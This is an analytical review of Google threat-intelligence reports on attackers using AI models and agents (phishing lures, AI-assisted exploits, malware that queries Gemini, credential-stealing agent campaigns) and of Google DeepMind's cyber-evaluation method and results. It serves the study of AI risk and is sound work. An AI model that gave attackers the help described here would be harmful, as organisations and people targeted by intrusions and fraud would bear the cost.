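Other groups in the report used Gemini to prepare deceptive messages and tools. APT42, an Iranian group that had used Gemini heavily in 2024, gave it targets' biographies and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a reply. It also used Gemini to debug code and research how to exploit flaws. A Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week and tried to build an AI system that would check code for weaknesses. Gemini refused the group's attempts to create capabilities that broke Google's rules.

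GTIG also obtained samples of a new malware family, HONESTCUE, which uses Gemini to generate code that downloads and starts a second piece of malware. The developer was probably one person or a small group at the proof-of-concept stage. GTIG points out that the request would not look malicious to someone who did not know it came from malware. Such requests are harder for a company to count as misuse than the openly malicious requests of 2024.

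The main subject of the February report was "distillation", in which someone questions a model systematically to train another model on its answers. GTIG identified more than 100,000 prompts in one such campaign. Those responsible for distillation were mostly companies and researchers, and copying a model is not a step in breaking into a network. These prompts therefore do not belong in a comparison with cyber evaluations.

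GTIG still reported that state-backed hackers were becoming more productive but had made no breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. It had noticed growing interest in agents. It had no evidence that the agent capabilities advertised on criminal markets were being used in real attacks, but its account of agents changed considerably within three months.

### An exploit for an unknown flaw

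The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes the first zero-day exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This flaw let anyone with a valid username and password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. Criminals working together planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. GTIG alerted the maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

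GTIG does not believe that the criminals used Gemini, but it concluded with high confidence that an AI model helped them find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. It based this conclusion on the structure of the exploit's code, its textbook style, its many explanatory notes and a made-up severity score.

The traces support the second claim better than the first, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. GTIG also argues that the type of flaw points to AI discovery. The tool's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the tool's own security rule. Conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe input, and tend to overlook such errors, whereas language models are increasingly good at working out what code is supposed to do. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but a careful human reader could have found it too. A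 log of the attacker's conversation with a model would be stronger evidence.

If GTIG is right, the January 2025 conclusion no longer holds for all attackers. Finding an unknown flaw takes skill, which limits who can attack well-maintained software. But the criminals' own skill still matters, and GTIG does not say how much of the work they did themselves.

The report also describes APT45, a North Korean group, working on known flaws at a scale that GTIG had not described before. The group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. GTIG considers the resulting collection of exploits impractical to manage without AI. This is an unusually clear case of throughput uplift, since the individual tasks were ordinary and only their volume changed.

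A suspected Chinese group also used agents in attacks on a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One system kept a record of the targets' exposed machines and chose between scanning tools, while another looked for vulnerabilities and tested whether they were real. GTIG does not report that the agents broke into either organisation. The case is good evidence that attackers were using agents for reconnaissance and early exploitation, but it does not show what those agents could do inside a network.

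The malware GTIG examined also shows AI use in the later phases of an attack. PROMPTSPY, an Android program first found by the security company ESET, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. It used these instructions to keep itself running, which is part of the installation phase. GTIG thinks the design could also serve other goals. Two other programs, used against Ukrainian organisations, contained large amounts of AI-written filler code to disguise their purpose. GTIG counted 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting in one of them.

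An appendix matches the uses of AI to 13 ATT&CK techniques. Six belong to resource development, three to reconnaissance and two to defense evasion (which MITRE had split into two tactics the month before). One belongs to initial access and one to command and control. None belong to collection, exfiltration or impact. The list does not cover all of GTIG's own cases, because it has no entry for how PROMPTSPY keeps itself running.

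Part of the May report covers attacks on AI software. In one, criminals tampered with widely used components and stole credentials from the companies that installed them. These cases should not be counted among attacks by people who use AI, because AI was the target.

### Six hours to steal thousands of credentials

The central case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (8 September 2026) is an attack that Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker, who was probably after money, had compromised an organisation's cloud systems. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for several agents. The agents scanned for vulnerabilities, fixed problems as they arose and kept changing the addresses they worked from.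 In less than six hours, the attacker planned, built and carried out a campaign that compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

The six hours do not include the original break-in. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the attackers compromised a cloud resource and then began the campaign. People also chose the goal and wrote the instructions. The agents then orchestrated the phases that led to the stolen credentials: finding vulnerable systems, exploiting them and collecting what they contained.

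The agents dealt with errors that would normally have required a person to step in, which is stronger evidence of change than their speed. The six-hour time is striking, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how long a skilled team with ordinary automated tools would have needed. Criminals have used automated tools to scan the internet for weak systems for many years.

GTIG also found evidence on the attackers' own infrastructure. A publicly accessible server held files with instructions for agents, and it soon hosted a working dashboard for more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services.

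Two Chinese espionage groups were less advanced. One used Gemini to design a system that would observe a target, decide what to do and carry it out, but GTIG saw only attempts to build it. Help Net Security describes the other as experimenting with a system for breaking in and continuing the attack, with help from Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. When a group can switch between three companies' models, each company may see only part of the operation.

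*Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, an article in the German trade publication IT-Administrator, reports that Chinese hackers use models to select targets and disguise malware, Iranian hackers to find email addresses and write phishing messages, and North Korean hackers to invent recruiters and job applicants. A Russian group used AI to try common passwords against many accounts and to hide its control servers.

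These groups appear under new names, so anyone counting groups across the reports could mistake them for new attackers and count them twice. Google Cloud's list of names matches the Iranian group, CALANQUE ION, with APT42, and the Chinese group, BASIN CASTLE, with TEMP.Hex, both of which were already in the February report.

Despite the six-hour campaign, GTIG had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security. GTIG said attackers' methods were maturing gradually. This is consistent with the Mandiant case if "fully autonomous" means that agents also carry out the initial break-in and make the choices that people made in that case.

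### Known flaws, exploited faster

When a software company publishes a fix, it also reveals that older versions have a flaw. Attackers can work out how to exploit the flaw and then look for organisations that have not installed the fix. By September, GTIG had seen attackers use both commercial and freely downloadable models to turn such disclosures into working exploits, and it described the attackers as progressing towards multi-stage exploit chains. The November edition also covers automated exploitation of newly patched flaws.

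John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, thinks attackers mostly use AI to go after known, unfixed flaws faster. APT45's thousands of prompts about published vulnerabilities fit this view well. The zero-day exploit of May does not, but it is a single case, and GTIG may have stopped it before it harmed anyone. If Hultquist is right, defenders' most immediate problem is how long they take to install fixes, and a test that measures only whether a model can discover unknown flaws would miss much of what attackers gain.

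Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) released two publications in autumn 2026 on attackers' use of agents. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant and dated 30 October, advises on recovering from intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar frameworks. These are agent systems for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026), published on 16 November, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. In it, GTIG writes that attackers are increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent systems.

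This is a stronger statement than GTIG made about agents in February, when it had seen interest in them but no use of the advertised products. It does not mean that attacks now run without people. The reports use "autonomous" for different degrees of human involvement, and the September attack began with human decisions even though it centred on autonomous agents.

### What the reports cover, phase by phase

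GTIG selects cases because they are notable, and does not give rates of use by attack phase. The January 2025 report gives a few proportions, such as APT42's share of Iranian use, but none that show whether hackers use Gemini more for reconnaissance than for exploitation. GTIG can therefore report a striking new case in one phase even if the number of attackers using AI in that phase has not grown.

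GTIG also widened its sources, beginning with state-backed users of one Google product and later adding criminals, recovered malware, Mandiant's investigations and other companies' models. Some of the apparent progress from chatbot questions to agents must reflect a change in what attackers did, because the agent tools of 2026 were not available to them in 2024. But GTIG would have found more kinds of misuse by searching more widely even if attackers' behaviour had stayed the same, so the changes between reports are best read as a record of when GTIG first documented each use.

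In the table below, "reported" means that GTIG documented at least one use of AI in that phase or said generally that attackers used AI in it. Planned and experimental uses count. "Not reported" means that GTIG described no such use, and a dash means no claim either way.

| Phase | Jan 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | May 2026 | Sep 2026 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | — |
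| Weaponization | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | — |
| Delivery | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | — |
| Exploitation | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Installation | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | — | — |
| Command and control | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | — |
| Actions on objectives | Reported | Reported | Reported | Not reported | Reported | — |

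## How Google DeepMind turned misuse records into test targets

In March 2025, two months after GTIG's first report on Gemini, Google DeepMind published a method for deciding what cyber evaluations should test. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted results that defenders could act on. If a model scores highly on an exercise in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code, a company cannot tell from that score alone whether to protect its software better or rewrite its plan for handling break-ins.

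In the method's four stages, Google DeepMind's researchers choose representative attack types, find the phases that take the most resources from attackers, design tests for those phases, and use the results to score how far a model reduces the resources an attack requires. They use Google's records of hackers using AI mainly in the first stage, and those records have less influence on the method than the paper's headline figure of "over 12,000" instances suggests.

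### The cost-collapse argument

Rodriguez and colleagues built their method around the main cyber risk they see in advanced AI. They argue that it could make phases of an attack much easier and cheaper where these have so far been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months, so attacks that rely on one have largely been limited to well-funded groups. If a model can do part of that work, more groups can carry out such attacks. The researchers expect a similar change in targeted phishing, where AI could do much of the attacker's work.

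A simple model in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) helps explain why cost matters so much. An attacker's expected profit is *p* × *V* − *C*, where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *V* is the value of the target and *C* is the cost of the attack. As an invented example, suppose a small firm's data is worth $50,000 to a thief, and an attack costs $2,000 and has a 2% chance of success. The thief can expect to lose $1,000 and will probably leave the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $200 with the same chance of success, the thief can expect to gain $800 from this firm and from each one like it. Many more targets are then worth attacking, even though AI hasn't enabled the thief to do anything new.

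How much an attacker saves by using a model depends on which phase of the attack it helps with. If a phase accounts for 3% of the attack's cost, a model that fully automates it saves only 3%. Google DeepMind therefore looks for bottlenecks, the phases that account for a large share of the cost. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (2025), Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa add that focusing tests on bottlenecks helps defenders decide where to put their resources.

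Even if AI eliminated the cost of one phase, the attacker would still bear the cost of the others. The cost of a whole attack would fall sharply only if several expensive phases became cheaper together, or if the attacker could reuse the work against many victims. The four stages also measure only the attacker's side, but the chance of success depends partly on what defenders spend, and AI may lower their costs too.

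Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks over time, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods that represents what households buy. The mix of attacks in the basket has to change as attackers change their behavior. If AI made phishing much cheaper but left other attacks as they were, attackers would presumably do more phishing, and a basket with the old proportions would understate AI's effect.

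### What the 12,000 instances are

The paper's abstract refers to "over 12,000 real-world instances of AI use in cyberattacks", which GTIG catalogued. Elsewhere the paper calls them "AI use attempts", and Flynn and colleagues also describe them as attempts. An attempt could be a request that the model refused, or one whose answer the hacker never used, so 12,000 instances don't necessarily mean 12,000 attacks. The paper doesn't define an instance, so one might be a single prompt, a conversation or a longer piece of work.

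The 12,000 instances probably overlap heavily with the records behind GTIG's January 2025 report. Rodriguez and colleagues list that report's data among their sources, and both datasets cover more than 20 countries. If the two datasets are largely the same, the instances mostly show what state-backed groups already known to Google did with Gemini, and contain little about criminals or about hackers who used other companies' models.

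Google DeepMind has published only a small part of this material. One table gives 30 examples of misuse, sorted by phase:

| Phase | Examples published | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | Research on defence organisations, staff and known software flaws |
| Weaponization | 4 | Malicious scripts, fake company profiles |
| Delivery and exploitation (one row) | 7 | More persuasive fraudulent business emails, attacks on routers |
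| Installation | 4 | Adding software to a victim's computers without notice |
| Command and control | 5 | Code for reading a computer's logs from a distance |
| Actions on objectives | 3 | Finding sensitive documents, extracting emails |

Like the counts in OpenAI's tables, these counts are not rates of use. The table also combines delivery and exploitation in one row, although evaluations treat the two phases very differently. It lists reverse engineering of security software both in that row and under reconnaissance.

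The paper charts how common different AI-assisted techniques were, but only for reconnaissance, so readers can't tell whether hackers used AI more often for reconnaissance than for installation. A breakdown of all 12,000 instances by phase would be the obvious figure to compare with the number of evaluations, though it would count attempts rather than attackers.

### Seven types of attack

To fill the basket, Google DeepMind combined the misuse records with evidence about attacks in general. That evidence came from Mandiant's analyses of break-ins and a list of significant incidents kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Google DeepMind also consulted security experts.

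The researchers then applied three criteria. *Prevalence* is how often a type of attack appears in real incidents, whether or not the attackers used AI. *Severity* covers financial loss, disruption, damage to reputation and the sensitivity of stolen data. The third criterion is *likelihood to benefit from AI*, which asks whether a model could give attackers substantial capability or throughput uplift. They arrived at seven types:

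| Attack type | What the attacker does | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Deceives people into opening a file or link, or revealing a password | Democratic National Committee email leak (2016) |
| Malware | Runs harmful software on the victim's machines | WannaCry (2017) |
| Denial of service | Overwhelms a service with traffic | Attack on Dyn (2016) |
| Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts communication between two parties and may alter it | Superfish (2015) |
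| SQL injection | Enters database commands through a flaw in a website | TalkTalk breach (2015) |
| Zero-day attack | Exploits a flaw unknown to the software's maker | Stuxnet (2010) |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants code that runs in other people's web browsers | Attacks on Roundcube webmail (2024) |

These types overlap. Stuxnet, the example of a zero-day attack, was also malware, and many phishing emails deliver malware. Some types describe how an attacker gets in, while denial of service describes what the attacker does to the victim and doesn't require a break-in. The list is a reasonable way to make sure tests draw on varied attacks, but nobody could use it to work out what share of real attacks belongs to each type.

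The misuse records bear mostly on the third criterion, where they are considered alongside earlier capability test results and the researchers' view of which work has depended on human ingenuity, time or special skills. Breach records can't easily replace the misuse records because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, incident reports and threat intelligence are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

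### Thirteen attacks, priced in days of work

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks by examining Mandiant's dataset, which includes detailed reconstructions and timelines of attacks, and by surveying ten experts at Google about thirteen historical attacks. The experts estimated the work in each phase in human-days (days of work by one person), and the researchers converted these estimates into money using a salary of $500,000 a year. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's cost.

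The invented attack on the turbine firm shows how the calculation works. Suppose an expert thinks it took the group 50 human-days:

| Phase | Human-days | Share of cost | Bottleneck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 10 | 20% | Yes |
| Weaponization | 20 | 40% | Yes |
| Delivery | 3 | 6% | No |
| Exploitation | 2 | 4% | No |
| Installation | 1 | 2% | No |
| Command and control | 6 | 12% | Yes |
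| Actions on objectives | 8 | 16% | Yes |

A salary of $500,000 over 250 working days is $2,000 a day, so the attack cost $100,000. Halving the salary would halve the total but leave each phase's share of it unchanged, because the same daily rate applies to every phase. The salary would affect the shares only if the estimates also included things the attackers bought, such as servers or stolen passwords.

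In the real survey, weaponization had the largest average share of the cost, at 35.94%, followed by reconnaissance at 19.20%. Installation had the smallest, at 3.20%. Much of the work in these attacks therefore seems to come before the attacker sends anything to the victim. OpenAI most often saw its models used in roughly the same preparatory phase, although that is also the phase a chatbot provider sees best.

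The averages are rough, even though they are given to two decimal places. Each comes from ten employees of the same company, who judged at most thirteen attacks and had to estimate how long the attackers spent on work done in secret. The ranking of weaponization far above installation is more informative than the exact percentages, because moderate errors in the estimates would not reverse it.

A deeper problem is that human-days measure skill poorly. The survey counts a day spent looking up employees' names the same as a day spent writing an exploit, although far more people can do the former. The cost-collapse argument is largely about rare expertise. A phase that takes someone with very unusual skills two days may stop most groups, but it would fall below the 10% threshold in a 50-day attack.

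Time also doesn't measure the risk of getting caught, which may explain an apparent disagreement in the paper. An appendix lists the difficulties attackers face in each type of attack, and for malware these include avoiding detection and keeping a lasting foothold on the victim's machine. Keeping a foothold is part of installation, the phase that took the least time in the survey. The appendix and the survey could both be right, because installing malware may take an hour and still be when security software is most likely to stop the attack. The difference matters because Google DeepMind goes on to claim that existing evaluations neglect evasion and persistence, and the survey's average for installation gives that claim little support.

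The appendix has no list for cross-site scripting, so the seven attack types of the first stage become six in the published bottleneck analysis.

### From a bottleneck to a score

For the third stage, Google DeepMind wanted tests that resemble the conditions attackers face, including incomplete information and active defences. Rodriguez and colleagues propose four measures of how much a model lowers the cost of a phase:

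- *Time to completion* compares the model with a person or with tools that do not use AI.
- *Success rate* shows how reliably the model does the task.
- *Capability level required* is an indirect measure of how much expertise the user still needs, judged for example by how complex the prompts have to be.
- *Scalability* is whether the model can repeat the task against many targets.

The researchers worked with outside partners to build 50 challenges covering intelligence gathering, operational security (avoiding detection and identification), vulnerability exploitation and malware development. They wrote new challenges because public ones might be in a model's training data. All 50 use the capture-the-flag format. Some contain one vulnerable program or machine, some require the model to finish a task without setting off security software, and others simulate a network of several machines.

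The fourth stage is supposed to combine the measurements into a "cost differential score" for the model. If a model halved the turbine group's reconnaissance time and cut its weaponization time by a quarter, it would save five days in each phase, and the attack would take 40 days instead of 50, or 20% less time. An earlier version of the paper suggests combining such results across the basket in a weighted average, with more weight for attack types or bottlenecks that are more common or critical.

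Google DeepMind has not published a numerical score of this kind. It reports how often a model solved the challenges and provides a heatmap of where models might lower costs, which again leaves out cross-site scripting. A success rate alone doesn't measure how much an attacker would save. A model that succeeds once in five attempts can keep trying if attempts are cheap and the victim can't see them, but it may be useless if every failure alerts the victim. To convert the rate into a cost, the researchers would also need to know how long the task takes a person, what an attempt costs and how much checking the model's work requires.

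### Phishing through the four stages

Phishing easily meets the criteria for the basket. An earlier version of the paper notes that it is consistently among the main ways attackers first get into a network, and the Democratic National Committee leak shows how much damage it can do. The misuse records support the third criterion, since the published examples include hackers asking for more convincing business emails and researching phishing techniques.

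In the second stage, the researchers identify three bottlenecks, each corresponding to a phase of the kill chain: gathering information about the target (reconnaissance), creating the malicious file or link (weaponization), and getting it to the target (delivery). The paper suggests that AI could search public information for likely victims, write believable emails and websites, and adapt each message to its recipient. Reconnaissance and weaponization are also expensive in the survey's averages, although those cover many kinds of attack, not just phishing.

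A good test for the first bottleneck might give a model public documents about an invented company and ask it to pick out the employees an attacker would approach. A test for the last could compare how many people open a message written by a model with how many open one written by a person. Google DeepMind built rather different challenges. The earlier version of the paper describes 32 of them and identifies the other 18 as variants. The five listed under reconnaissance mostly involve examining computers and networks, though elsewhere the researchers list gathering public information among the skills they tested. None of the four challenges under delivery involves writing a deceptive message.

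One of the attack types with the clearest evidence of AI misuse has no challenge that tests its most distinctive step, persuading a person. The challenge format probably explains much of this gap. A computer can check whether a model has found a hidden string, but judging whether an email would deceive someone requires human participants or a convincing substitute.

The fourth stage should include an estimate of how much cheaper a model makes phishing. The heatmap has a row for phishing, but the challenges provide little evidence about writing messages, so any judgement about that part has to come from elsewhere. A later risk model, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), estimates expected yearly losses for several attack scenarios. Among them, a phishing scenario showed the largest increase in risk from the AI systems of the time. The reasons given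 were help with personalised emails and with collecting information about targets, much the same advantages that Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed, but these reasons came from language models that the researchers used as simulated experts. The result suggests that phishing is a sensible test target, but it does not measure what attackers have gained.

### Which evidence decides what

Google DeepMind used different evidence for each decision on the way from misuse records to tests:

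| Decision | Evidence that mainly settles it |
|---|---|
| Which attack types are common and severe | Incident databases, Mandiant's breach records, consulted experts |
| Which attack types AI could help with | GTIG's misuse records, earlier capability tests, the researchers' judgement |
| Which phases are bottlenecks | Mandiant's timelines, the survey of ten Google experts |
| What each challenge contains and how hard it is | Outside partners, expert judgement, comparison with public tasks |
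| How well a model does | Results of the challenges |

Misuse records are prominent in only one of these decisions. A phase counts as a bottleneck because it used to take a lot of work, not because hackers often use AI in it. Even if all 12,000 attempts had concerned installation, the experts would have given the same estimates of how much work installation took in thirteen historical attacks.

Records from 2024 show what hackers tried with the models they had then, so a method that followed them closely would test for past misuse. Attackers' costs can point to phases where a better model would help them a great deal, even if nobody has tried it yet. But choosing phases by cost depends on a forecast that attackers will use AI where their work is most expensive. They might instead use it where it is easiest or least likely to get them caught. Google has both the survey's results and the full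 misuse data, so it could check this forecast by comparing them phase by phase.

Outsiders would struggle to repeat the method because they lack GTIG's catalogue and Mandiant's full records. In July 2026, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* still listed the analysis of capability bottlenecks among the foundations the field needs to build. It also proposed a shared dataset of past operations that would record attackers' capabilities, aims and constraints in a standard form. That information is now scattered across incident reports, case studies and threat intelligence, which describe attacks inconsistently.

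## What Google DeepMind's tests found and whether they show a gap

Google DeepMind ran its 50 challenges on one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, which solved 11. The challenges came from Pattern Labs, a company that builds and runs such tests. Google DeepMind has not published them, so outsiders can't check what they measure.

The score is now out of date because Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, which its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers. The 2025 tests still matter because Google DeepMind used them to argue that other evaluations miss important parts of an attack.

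### Eleven of fifty

Rodriguez and colleagues gave the model 30 turns per attempt and let it run one command per turn. An attempt succeeded if the flag appeared anywhere in a command, in its output or in the model's own text.

Thirty commands may be plenty for one vulnerable program, but on a network of several machines, an attacker could use up most of them just finding out what is there. Some failures may therefore be due to the command limit rather than a lack of skill, so the results are a low estimate of what the model could have done with more commands.

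| Difficulty | What the challenge demands | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following simple orders | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common flaw that is not well hidden | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining flaws | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | Combining different kinds of insight, with substantial programming | 12 | 1 |

The model succeeded much less often on the hard challenges, which can trouble experienced specialists, than on the easy ones, which newcomers to security work should be able to solve.

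An earlier version of the paper reports slightly different results, with 12 challenges solved, six of them easy and none hard. It also reports 1,270 attempts, about 25 per challenge, of which 209 (16%) succeeded. If the attempts were spread evenly, about 305 were on the 12 solved challenges and roughly two-thirds of those succeeded, so few of the 12 can have been solved by only a single lucky attempt.

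Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out a complete attack nor significantly assist with a high-impact one. The scores easily support the conclusion about complete attacks, but the one about assistance is harder to draw from them because no human attacker took part in the tests. A model that fails to finish a task alone might still save a skilled person several hours of work on it.

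The researchers also found that AI gave attackers more speed, scale and throughput, but for this they relied partly on the misuse records.

### Success rates by skill

Google DeepMind sorted the challenges into four skill groups and published a success rate for each. Operational security (staying hidden) had the highest rate at 40%, followed by malware development at 30%, reconnaissance at 11.11% and exploitation at 6.25%.

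The sizes of the groups can be worked out from these rates, assuming that every challenge belongs to one group and counts once. A rate of 6.25% requires 16 challenges or a multiple of 16. Likewise, 11.11% requires a multiple of nine, 30% a multiple of ten and 40% a multiple of five. Only two combinations of such numbers add up to 50, and only one of them gives 11 solved challenges in total:

| Skill | Published success rate | Inferred count | Rough 95% interval |
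|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 40% | 6 of 15 | 20–64% |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 | 2–43% |
| Exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 | 1–28% |

The counts are inferred, because Google DeepMind did not publish them in this form, but they are probably correct because they fit the published rates exactly. The intervals are calculated from these counts and show that so few challenges can establish little. For example, one more success in reconnaissance would have doubled the published rate.

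The intervals for operational security and exploitation overlap only between 20% and 28%. If the model were equally good at both, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. But this is the most extreme of six comparisons between the groups, so it is weaker evidence of a real difference than if someone had predicted it.

Differences in difficulty are a bigger problem. The model solved six of the ten strawman and easy challenges (60%) but only five of the 40 medium and hard ones (12.5%). If nine of the ten simpler challenges concerned operational security and none concerned exploitation, a model equally good at both skills would, at those rates, solve about six of the 15 operational security challenges and two of the 16 exploitation challenges. Those results are close to the inferred counts of six and one.

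A split that uneven is unlikely, but a less uneven one could explain part of the difference. A breakdown of the challenges by both skill and difficulty would show whether it does. Without that breakdown, the rates are only weak evidence that Gemini was better at hiding than at exploiting flaws.

### The claim that evaluations miss parts of an attack

In the revised paper, Rodriguez and colleagues claim that existing evaluations concentrate on exploitation and overlook reconnaissance, evasion, obfuscation (disguising code or activity so that its purpose is hard to see) and persistence. They also say that AI could help attackers a great deal in these areas, which would make the limited testing a coverage gap.

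Google DeepMind's list of overlooked areas has varied. The earlier version of the paper leaves out reconnaissance and describes reconnaissance inside a network as "not strictly overlooked by prior work". Flynn and colleagues mention only evasion and persistence in their summary for a general audience. Those two areas appear consistently, so reconnaissance is the most doubtful item on the list.

The paper doesn't count existing evaluations by phase, which would be the obvious evidence for such a claim. Its review of earlier work sorts evaluations by format, such as CTF challenges and multiple-choice questions, and discusses the software that turns a model into an agent. The review shows which formats were popular, but not how many evaluations scored persistence.

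Google DeepMind's benchmark measures how well Gemini does on 50 new challenges. Gemini would have scored the same whether other developers had tested evasion thoroughly or not at all, so it is hard to see how the benchmark could have "revealed" the gap, as the earlier version states. The claim about other evaluations has to rest on the researchers' knowledge of the field. That knowledge is some evidence, but outsiders can't check it as they could check a count.

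Persistence also fits badly with the researchers' argument about cost. They place it in the installation phase, which was among the cheapest in their expert survey and seems to have been a bottleneck in only two of the thirteen attacks. Persistence might still matter a lot, because losing access can ruin an operation that took months to prepare, but the survey did not measure that risk.

The benchmark does little to fill this part of the gap. A table in the paper sorts 32 representative challenges by phase. Exploitation has the most, with eight, and the researchers say it is also the best-covered phase elsewhere. Reconnaissance has five, installation has the fewest, with three, and each of the remaining phases has four.

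The table's column headings are a misleading guide to how well the benchmark tests persistence, which means keeping access to a compromised system. None of the three entries under installation is clearly about persistence, and one is about attacking remote services, which ATT&CK lists as a way of moving between machines. The clearest persistence technique in the table, changing a process that the operating system runs, is under delivery.

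The table also has no phishing task, although phishing is the first of Google DeepMind's seven attack types. The researchers do not name deception among the overlooked areas either, but their own method, applied strictly, would probably have put it near the top.

Tests of persuasion are more expensive than CTF challenges, but Google has shown that it can run them. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study in which 610 people either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards with common arguments on a topic. The researchers measured whether participants had changed their views, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. The study tested manipulation in general, but a similar design could work for phishing.

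### The case for the claim

The claim about evasion is stronger than it seems without a count, because the usual evaluation formats do little to test evasion. In a typical CTF challenge, the model attacks a single machine and the exercise ends when it finds the flag. Unless the designers add monitoring, nobody is trying to detect the model, so it has no need to hide its activity. It also has no use for access that lasts beyond the exercise. A multiple-choice test measures only what the model knows about evasion.

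Rodriguez and colleagues describe both formats as common in early 2025. By design, most evaluations in these formats would not have scored evasion or persistence. Counting the evaluations that tested each attack phase would probably have confirmed this, and it would have been more convincing than the benchmark results.

The survey is also a poor measure of how much evasion matters. Evasion has no phase of its own in the kill chain because attackers try to avoid detection throughout an attack. The paper's appendix on attackers' difficulties lists avoiding detection or getting past a defence for five of its six attack types, all except phishing. The survey divided each attack's cost among seven phases, so the cost of any evasion was spread across them and has no separate total. The low figure for installation is therefore evidence against the importance of persistence, but it has little bearing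 on evasion.

The results by skill offer some further support. Gemini solved one of the 16 exploitation challenges (6%) and, on the inferred counts, ten of the other 34 (29%). An evaluation limited to exploitation would have made it look considerably weaker than it was. The uncertainty about difficulty applies to these results too, but they show why a test of one skill shouldn't stand in for a test of hacking in general.

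Some evaluations had already moved beyond single machines. In July 2025, four months after Google DeepMind's paper, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* described tests that ranged from standalone CTF challenges to simulations of complex networks. Anthropic ran them with Pattern Labs, which also developed Google DeepMind's challenges. A simulated network can include defenders, but it tests evasion only if the testers score the model for staying hidden, since a model that sets off alarms may still reach the flag.

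On balance, the claim is convincing for evasion, which includes most obfuscation. It is plausible that few tests covered persistence, but the researchers give little reason to think that AI would save attackers much there. For reconnaissance, the claim depends on what the word means. CTF challenges often require a model to examine a computer, whereas many of the hackers in Google's records used Gemini to research people and organisations. Evaluations could test technical reconnaissance well and still miss that kind of research.

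### How Google has used the framework since

Google uses the method in its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The rules define "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google does nothing to reduce it. Below each level is an alert threshold, meant to warn the company before a model reaches that level. Google has revised the rules several times, most recently in April 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*.

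Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro gives the fullest public account of this use. Google cites Rodriguez and colleagues for its analysis of cyber risk. As in the paper's survey, experts estimated the cost of each phase of more than ten very damaging attacks. Google also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

The gap claim depends on that second estimate. The possible saving from a phase is its share of the cost multiplied by the share of its work that AI could take over. For example, automating half of a phase that makes up 30% of the cost could save an attacker 15%. Google doesn't report either set of estimates, so readers can't tell whether the estimated saving is larger for evasion or persistence than for exploitation.

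The 50 challenges became the first version of what Google calls its "key skills" benchmark. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an outside survey of what AI developers test, describes an earlier stage. Google then used the benchmark to measure uplift, and used three other sets of CTF challenges mainly to test how well a model could hack on its own. By the time of Gemini 3 Pro, Google had retired its other cyber evaluations because they added little information. (The institute counts eight key-skills challenges, whereas Google counts 50. It may have been describing a subset.)

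Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold for cyber uplift. Google then tested it on a second, more realistic set of 13 challenges, each simulating a whole attack. The model solved none of these from start to finish, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Both sets of results helped Google decide whether it could release the model under its own rules.

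Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with one for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the difference does not measure progress alone because Google also changed the test conditions. Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro more attempts. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would have a 33% chance of solving a challenge in 20 attempts and a 78% chance in 75, the number Gemini 3 Pro had. Gemini 3 Pro also had longer attempts and extra tools, including web search. Google warns against a strict comparison, although these changes are unlikely to account for the whole improvement.

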